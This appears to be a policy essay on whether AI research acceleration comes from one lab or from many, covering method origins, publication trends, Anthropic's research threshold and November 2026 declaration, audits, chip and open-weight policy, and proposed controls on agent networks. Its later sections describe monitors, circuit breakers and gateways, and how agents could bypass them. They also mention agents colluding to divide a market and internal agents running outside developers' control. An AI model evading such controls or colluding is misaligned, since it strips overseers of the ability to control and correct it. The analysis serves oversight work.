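*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) traced the origins of 36 methods used to train two leading open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Because developers used these methods, the list is more informative than a count of citations. Academics originated seven of the 36 (19%), and companies the other 29.

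*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) attributes 4,851 papers on large general-purpose models to academic institutions and 1,425 to companies, so academics wrote about three quarters of them. Either company research is more useful to model builders, or model builders pay more attention to it.

But not every company is a leading lab. Going by where the researchers worked, 19 of the 29 company methods came from Google, Meta, OpenAI or DeepSeek. The other ten came from Microsoft, Nvidia and smaller firms, including a Chinese company that invented a method both models use to encode word order. By this count, 17 of the 36 methods, or 47%, came from outside those four companies. DeepSeek invented only five of the 17 methods on its list, and Barnett thinks even that share is probably inflated, because developers tend to cite their own work.

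The academic share seems to have fallen. Academics originated four of the ten methods from before 2020, but only three of the 26 since. These numbers are small, and a model's developers may describe their own recent work in more detail than other people's.

The dates also show roughly how long the methods took to be adopted. In the table, a method's age is the time from its publication to the report on the model that used it. Hardware is the computing power used in the original research, measured in Nvidia H100 chips.

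| Method | Origin | Hardware, in H100s | Model | Age, in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on high-quality data near the end | Academic | Not known | Llama 3 | 2 |
| Predicting several tokens at once | Meta | Not known | DeepSeek-V3 | 8 |
| Splitting long texts across chips | Academic | 400 | Llama 3 | 10 |
| Keeping chips busy while they wait for one another | Company in Singapore | 5 | DeepSeek-V3 | 13 |
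| FlashAttention, which cuts memory traffic | Academic | 2.5 | Llama 3 | 26 |

The 12 methods that DeepSeek took from elsewhere had a median age of about three years. That overstates the usual delay, because developers keep using good methods. The Transformer, the 2017 design behind most language models, is older each time a new model uses it, even though labs adopted it long ago. The two-month figure could understate the delay, since Meta may have found much the same technique independently. Recording the first leading model to use each method would avoid counting the years after adoption.

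### How quickly ideas pass between labs

A developer can sometimes reproduce a breakthrough without a full description of it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team knew only the outlines of its design but came fairly close to its performance within seven months. After OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, several other labs had reasoning models of their own within months.

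By Cloutier and colleagues' measure, open-weight developers took 8.5 months to match that first reasoning model and between 4.8 and 6 months to match the first models that worked reliably as agents. These times include training, and some followers may have copied a model's answers without learning its methods. The times are therefore a better measure of how fast capabilities spread than of how fast ideas spread.

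Ideas can also spread through people and tools. In June 2026, The Information reported that Noam Shazeer, whose research underlies much of modern AI, was leaving Google DeepMind for OpenAI. *Drivers of large language model diffusion* describes how several developers used Megatron-LM, Nvidia's free software for training on many chips, to build models including Meta's OPT-175B and the open-weight model BLOOM. The software saved these developers work, although Nvidia wasn't one of the labs competing for the best language model.

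Epoch AI expects exchanges between leading labs and outsiders to help both sides. Small labs copy the leaders, and the leaders read academic papers and hire the people who write them. These exchanges support the idea that improvements circulate, but they give outsiders no particular advantage.

### Whether labs publish less

If leading labs stop publishing, outsiders have less to build on. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used language models to analyse 56,800 papers from five major AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share of experimental papers with at least one industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell.

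Companies could have published more papers each year even as their share fell, because annual output at these conferences grew tenfold over the decade. Which papers they chose to publish probably matters more. Since 2018, papers with industry authors have tended to document their methods better than purely academic ones. Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies may now publish mainly work that no longer gives them a competitive advantage.

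*More than half of AI start-ups have never published a research paper* (Xu, 2026) describes a study of 317 private AI companies that had been valued at more than $1 billion. Over half had never taken a leading role in a scientific paper, and the group produced 0.1% of the AI papers published in 2025. OpenAI accounted for nearly 40% of the group's citations, yet only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had led five or more papers. The study left out blog posts and technical reports, where many AI companies now describe their work, so it understates how much they publish.

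But those reports have become less informative. According to Stanford HAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, dataset sizes or training times of several of their largest models. Stanford University (2025) found that the whole industry was opaque about training data and training compute.

Outside research still helps a secretive lab, because the lab can read it without sharing its own. If every lab reads the same papers, those papers speed up all of them, and private discoveries determine who leads. Greater secrecy is therefore some evidence that one lab could pull ahead, but it doesn't show that the lab has stopped depending on others.

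### Who can afford to test an idea

Good ideas don't always need much hardware. About half of Barnett's 36 methods needed no more than eight H100s, and Google's researchers trained the original Transformer models on one machine with eight older chips. But in a 2024 survey described in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), a typical academic AI researcher could use only about four chips at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting more.

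The hardware used to develop successful methods has also grown by about 2.1 times a year. An academic group would have to double its chips roughly every 11 months to keep up. If the trend continues to 2028, the median new method will need about 1,000 H100s. These figures exclude failed experiments and later tests at full scale, so finding a method takes more compute than this.

Small tests can also miss the best ideas. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared Transformers with LSTMs, the older design they replaced. To match the Transformer, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation at a low level of performance and 29 times as much at a higher level. Extrapolating to the amount of computation typical of notable models in 2023 gives an early Transformer an advantage of about 350-fold. A researcher with only a few chips might see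 a useful improvement and not realise how much larger it would be with more computation.

The extrapolation is uncertain because Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million parameters. They have also revised their estimate of the total efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 to 3,360-fold, about half the figure Tadepalli used. The main result still seems plausible, and it favours organisations that can test a promising idea at several model sizes.

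Those are mostly companies. Industry produced over 90% of notable AI models in 2025, and Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute that year as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. The figures on agent capacity showed that the leading labs don't use most of the world's AI compute, but much of the rest serves customers and isn't available for testing new training methods.

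Outsiders are most likely to advance AI where a small test gives a reliable answer. FlashAttention performs the same calculation as the method it replaced, only faster, so nobody had to train a large model to check it. Agents are also best at tasks with checkable answers. If public models help outsiders speed up AI, the first clear signs may be faster programs and better data filters, with new model designs coming later.

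### What each position predicts

If acceleration is distributed, leading models should use more methods recently developed outside the labs that built them. Labs should also adopt these methods sooner, and outsiders should produce more of them after getting better agents. If acceleration comes from one lab, leading models should use fewer recent outside methods. If organisations are all accelerating because they have more chips, the number of methods passing between them should not change in any particular way.

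Repeating Barnett's count every year would test these predictions, but secrecy could distort the results. Suppose a model uses ten methods from outsiders and ten from its own lab. If all twenty are public, the outsiders' visible share is 50%. If the next model has the same mix but the lab hides eight of its own methods, the visible share rises to 10 out of 12, or 83%, although the true share is still 50%. A rising outside share would therefore be weak evidence for distributed acceleration unless the lab also disclosed how many methods it kept private.

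Barnett's list stops in December 2024, before the recent acceleration, and leaves out closed models and the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models, so it can't be used to decide between the positions. An adequate series would cover both and estimate how much each method contributed, because an advance like the Transformer matters more than many small adjustments. Labs could give an auditor the origin and date of each method in a new model without revealing how the private methods work. The auditor could then ask outside inventors which AI model, if any, they had used. Their answers would connect the release of one model to the improvement of another.

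## Where to intervene under each path

If one lab's automated research drives the acceleration, anyone who wants to check on it or slow it down can go to that lab, which keeps records, controls its own chips and can switch its agents off. If the acceleration comes from improvements passing between many organisations, no single company controls it, and the places to intervene are the things the organisations share, such as chips, downloadable models and the software that connects their agents.

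### A threshold for automated research

Some AI companies promise to take certain steps once their models become capable enough or progress becomes fast enough. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, sets such a threshold for AI research. Anthropic counts it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. It is also met if Anthropic sees or expects AI capabilities improving at twice the earlier rate, automation is plausibly a substantial reason, and the trend seems likely to bring further acceleration.

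The new pace has to be double what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. It also has to be double the fastest pace Anthropic saw over at least three model generations before AI contributed much. In Anthropic's example, training compute grows 3-fold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows 9-fold. Doubling that pace means two years of growth in one, or 9² = 81-fold. If compute still only triples, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which would normally take three years.

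Readers of an earlier version could have thought the doubling referred to researchers' productivity, so Anthropic clarified the wording in April 2026. The two readings differ greatly, because with the equal weights Cotra used, doubling research labour makes software progress 1.41 times as fast and overall progress only 1.21 times as fast.

The ratio also depends on the choice of baseline. METR's figure of 1.9 compares Anthropic's new pace with an old one of about 15 points a year. If the fastest earlier stretch had run at 18 points a year (an invented figure), the ratio would be 1.6. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not by 15 July. Both could be right, because METR's assessment ran until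 late October.

### The declaration of November 2026

Anthropic used its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public, to announce that it had met the threshold. Zinner compared three versions of the filing. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It did not name those models or say how much acceleration it expected from them.

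One day earlier, Anthropic had published the system card (a safety report on a single model) for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic did not think the model had met the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible, since a company can expect its research to speed up before any one model shows it.

The declaration did not stop or slow any training. At the threshold, Anthropic plans to run ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development, and have AI search the logs for threats. It also plans to test its models' alignment systematically and get better at finding ways around its own safeguards. It will report on all of this work, with at least one outside reviewer, under the same plans. Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" and would publish more. By 12 November, Zinner had found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or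 on its policy page.

*Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026) reports that Anthropic also said in the 2 November filing that it had no plans to let Claude design and build future frontier models without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if that became possible. It was considering a policy change to preserve human control.

Anthropic recommends stronger measures for the whole industry. At this threshold, a developer should make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state couldn't use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Its controls should also restrain malicious insiders, including the chief executive. Anthropic says it can't commit to these measures alone, because a careful developer that stopped would leave the least careful ones to set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that some of the recommendations used to be unilateral commitments.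 The argument about rivals makes sense for a pause, but it is much weaker for controls on insiders, because a company can limit its own chief executive's access to its models whatever its rivals do.

### When a pause would work

Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment only if it has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would delay until it could make a strong case that the catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

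This promise applies only if one lab is clearly ahead. In October, Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on the ECI, and neither could test the other's unreleased models. Even if Anthropic was ahead, it probably could not have had clear evidence of its lead.

The same condition largely determines how much a pause would achieve. If the leader is eight months ahead and stops training, the frontier stands still for about eight months, until the next lab catches up. If two labs are level and one stops, the frontier keeps moving. The frontier could stand still for longer than the length of the lead if followers mostly copy the leader's outputs, since they would soon run out of new outputs to copy.

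Anthropic has therefore looked for a joint slowdown. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that in June the company suggested the world might benefit from slower development if its peers agreed and someone could enforce it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the October filing to mean that Anthropic will accept evaluators embedded in the company but will slow down only with the rest of the industry. Mowshowitz also considers automating AI research the core of the company's business plan, which gives it a strong reason not to stop first.

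### Audits, internal models and stolen weights

An auditor's access limits what an audit of a lab can establish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. METR's assessment of Anthropic's pace used far more internal data but was heavily redacted. Brinsa adds that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself.

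An audit at one lab can't show whether research at the others is moving at the same speed. The closest thing to a joint exercise is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. It assessed the risk that such agents might run outside their developers' control and doesn't compare the labs' research speeds, but it shows that competing labs will give the same outside organisation access.

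The US government has asked for something broader. *What's In A Name?* (law firm Arnold & Porter, November 2026) describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed on 29 September. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports the deadlines the White House announced on 3 December. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the companies have to choose their auditors.

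Audits under the accord would suit single-lab acceleration fairly well, because most of the leading closed labs are on the list. They would cover less if acceleration is distributed, because the list omits Moonshot and also Amazon, which had the best American open-weight model in December. The deadlines also don't limit how fast a lab may progress.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, is looser still. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, with no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

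Auditors also need to know which models a lab uses but hasn't released. Anthropic's risk reports, due every three to six months, must cover internal models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones. At a minimum, that includes any model doing fully autonomous research on a large scale. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that Anthropic's August report disclosed an internal model, Model 2, which the company doesn't plan to release.

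Between reports, Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis once it determines that an internal model is much riskier. The 30 days start at that decision, not when staff first use the model. If the decision takes 60 days, outsiders may not hear about the model until day 90, and Forethought thinks training the next model takes about that long. The deadline would be harder to delay if the 30 days started on the first day of wide internal use. Brinsa reports that METR already had those dates for Anthropic's models.

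Securing a model's weights (its trained parameters) also matters more if one lab is ahead. At the research threshold, Anthropic recommends protection roughly equal to level 4 on the five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. A thief who steals the best weights today saves perhaps four to eight months, because an open-weight model of about the same ability will probably be available within that time. If a single lab were two years ahead, the same theft would save two years and could give a second organisation with enough chips its own automated researchers.

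### Chips and open weights

Chip supply is one of the few things that affect every developer, so it is the obvious place to act against common-cause acceleration and one of the better places if acceleration is distributed. But limits on new chips leave the existing ones running. At roughly the rates Li and Tadepalli estimated, computing capacity grows 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency 2.5-fold, so effective compute grows 6.5-fold. If nobody could install a new chip for a year but software kept improving at the same rate, effective compute would still grow 2.5-fold, slightly less than half the usual exponential rate.

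A limit on new chips would be least effective against a software explosion, which is people's main worry. In Forethought's version, the explosion starts in a lab with a fixed stock of chips, so a ban on new ones would not prevent it. A limit could even help the leading lab if it already owned enough chips and its rivals did not. Governments would have to restrict how labs use the chips they have, which again requires auditing the labs.

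Developers can't recall a model's weights once they are public, so any precautions have to come before the release. A cautious developer could try to remove the safeguards from its own copy, because outsiders will try. It could also delay the release until defenders have used the model to fix the flaws it can find. Neither precaution works if another developer has already released an equally capable model.

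National rules have the same problem. In December, Moonshot's best open-weight model was well ahead of any American one. An American ban on releasing weights would have left the open-weight frontier where it was, and American researchers would have had to build on Chinese models. A rule that covered the leading developers in both countries could slow the spread of new capabilities.

If one lab is pulling away, restricting open weights would strengthen its lead, because many outsiders use open-weight models to keep up. The case for banning a model's open release is therefore strongest when acceleration is distributed and the model adds a serious danger that existing open-weight models lack.

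If release rules fail, people can still prepare for the capabilities to spread. Kapoor and colleagues call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. In cybersecurity, AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed leading closed models of similar ability by four to seven months, which gave defenders that long to prepare. That is enough time for a hospital that installs security fixes within three months, but not for one that takes a year.

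### Identity, logs and penalties for agents

Before anyone can control a network of agents, they have to know who owns each one. Tomašev and colleagues would give every agent an unforgeable cryptographic identity in a central directory, tied to the verified legal identity of its owner. The owner would also be accountable for any other agents that agent created. This would make it possible to trace harm to a person or company. The directory would also have to name the model each agent runs on, as would records of agents' exchanges.

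Agents' actions would go into a log that nobody can edit undetected. Each entry would contain a short code calculated from the previous entry, so changing an old entry would make every later code wrong. Investigators could then trace a harmful result back through a chain of agents to the decision that started it.

*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) builds on this proposal with a "governance graph", a formal map of who may act, what overseers can observe, how they review the evidence and which actions carry penalties. It argues that testing agents one at a time isn't enough. Agents that each pursue a harmless goal, such as earning a profit, have learned to divide up a market without being told to collude.

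Tomašev and colleagues propose making obedience to the rules the most profitable choice. If breaking a rule gains an agent $10 and overseers catch one violation in twenty, the fine has to exceed $200 to make the violation unprofitable. If good logs let them catch half, the fine only has to exceed $20. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that agents pay a deposit before they take on high-stakes work, which solves the problem of collecting the fine. But the calculation assumes that agents respond to expected losses, and an agent with a goal that money can't affect might not.

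### DeepMind's controls on runaway intelligence

Tomašev and colleagues propose static, dynamic and emergency controls to guard against runaway improvement in a network. Static controls are always on and divide the market into smaller ones with barriers between them. For example, an agent that runs code could not directly call an agent that holds data, but would have to send its request through a slow, monitored gateway.

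Dynamic controls switch on when an automatic monitor detects a warning sign, such as one group taking over a large share of the computing power, an agent creating new agents unusually quickly, or a sudden jump in test scores. Suppose an agent that normally creates five helpers a day creates 400, and its group's share of the market's computing power rises from 2% to 30%. The monitor could isolate the group and cap its resources. A successful product launch might produce similar signs, so operators would need a quick way to release groups that had done nothing wrong.

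Emergency controls apply to the whole market. Operators could disable the most dangerous tools, such as those that let agents modify themselves, or slow down all communication between agents. Circuit breakers modeled on those at stock exchanges would start with higher fees and limits on requests, and could end by pausing all non-essential activity.

The main objection to these controls is that they all assume a closed market. Tomašev and colleagues want the market separated from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure, with people checking an agent's output before it affects the outside world. But today's agents shop on ordinary websites, often through a standard browser. An agent could bypass the gateway, and an owner could run an open-weight model elsewhere to avoid the fees.

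Tomašev and colleagues concede much of this. They say the framework is for a future network, not the present one. They also describe a "leakage problem", which is that agents are valuable because they can affect the real world, but every channel that lets them do so is also a way out. The volume of output could overwhelm the people checking it. Safer agents may also cost more to run, so less safe ones could undercut them.

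They propose starting with narrow markets that have a few monitored channels, and learning from those. They also argue that rules for visible exchanges between agents may be easier to enforce than rules for the hidden reasoning of one very capable system. That seems plausible where agents need something only the market provides, such as customers or payment. Labs that rent out models can also cut off an agent's access, whichever website it is on. Neither market rules nor access cutoffs work on someone who has downloaded a model and wants nothing from the market.

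Oddly, the proposal today fits best inside a single lab, where one company owns all the agents, controls the network and can log every exchange. Anthropic's plan to record and analyse all critical development work is already close to the DeepMind log. A lab could also add barriers between groups of research agents and an automatic limit on how fast the agents multiply, without waiting for anyone to build an insulated economy.

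### The cost of the wrong guess

Logs, agent identities and faster security fixes are useful whether one lab or many organisations drive the acceleration, but the usefulness of other measures depends on which it is.

| What is true | Policy aims at one lab | Policy aims at the whole ecosystem |
|---|---|---|
| Single-lab acceleration | Auditors see the right records, and a pause can work. The main cost is delay at one company. | Thousands of firms register their agents while the lab's internal agents stay outside the market. Its lead grows unchecked. |
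| Distributed acceleration | The audited lab may slow down, but others soon reach the same level. Developers release weights that nobody can recall. | The rules affect the channels through which improvements pass. The main cost is the burden on many harmless users. |

Let p be the probability that acceleration comes mainly from one lab. Let A be the loss from targeting one lab when the ecosystem is the main source, and B the loss from targeting the ecosystem when one lab is. Suppose the correct choice loses little in either case. Targeting the lab is then better when p × B > (1 − p) × A, or when p > A / (A + B). If B is three times A, this threshold is 25%, so policymakers should start with the lab even if they think there is only a 30% chance that it is the main source.

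I.J. Good's intelligence explosion is the main reason to think B could be larger. If each doubling comes sooner than the last, a lab that nobody is watching may soon be beyond the reach of any regulator. Outsiders can see capabilities that spread through released models, because they can test those models. But a dangerous model can't be recalled once it is released, so A isn't small either.

Policymakers can avoid part of this choice by auditing every leading lab in the same way. Half a dozen audits cost far less than registering millions of agents. The audits would also show whether the labs are speeding up together, which would improve the estimate of p. But if more chips are the common cause, neither lab audits nor agent rules would address it.

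### Information that arrives late

Suppose a lab reports its progress every quarter and outside reviewers take three months to check each report. The figures for January to March come out at the start of July. By the end of September, just before the next figures come out, the newest published ones are six months old. In those six months, a lab moving at double speed has made a year of progress at its old pace.

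The actual delays in 2026 were nearly as long. METR published its review of Anthropic's February risk report in May. Anthropic's next report came out on 14 August and described its models as of 15 July. METR published its review of the section on automated research on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July. At 1.9 times the old pace, the lab would have made about seven months of ordinary progress in those 113 days.

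Regulators can allow for delayed data by setting a lower trigger. Suppose a lab's pace rises steadily to double its old level over a year, and they want to act when it doubles. If their figures are six months old, they have to act when the latest figure is 1.5. If the figures are one month old, they could wait until about 1.9. A lower trigger causes more false alarms, because a measured speed-up of 1.5 may be mostly noise. It would make sense to attach lighter measures to it, such as more frequent audits, and save a pause for stronger evidence. Anthropic suggests that earlier thresholds with less demanding measures may be sensible.

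Another way to deal with the delay is to count an expected doubling, as Anthropic's rule does. This allowed the company to make its declaration in November, but outsiders have to trust the forecasts because Anthropic redacted them.

A threshold also gives companies a reason to manipulate the measurement. A lab that wants to stay below 2 can choose a fast period as its baseline, attribute the speed-up to new staff or put off a decision about an internal model. A lab about to sell shares may prefer to look fast. Critics quoted by Bloomberg have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by calling them dangerous.

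The best protection against manipulation is to fix the baseline and the tests before the results are in, use several measures with different weaknesses, and let the auditor keep the data. Anthropic also shares unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version misleads, and commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year. Manipulation is still possible, but it would be easier without a threshold, because a company could call any speed-up modest. METR could challenge the wording of Anthropic's August report because Anthropic had named a number.
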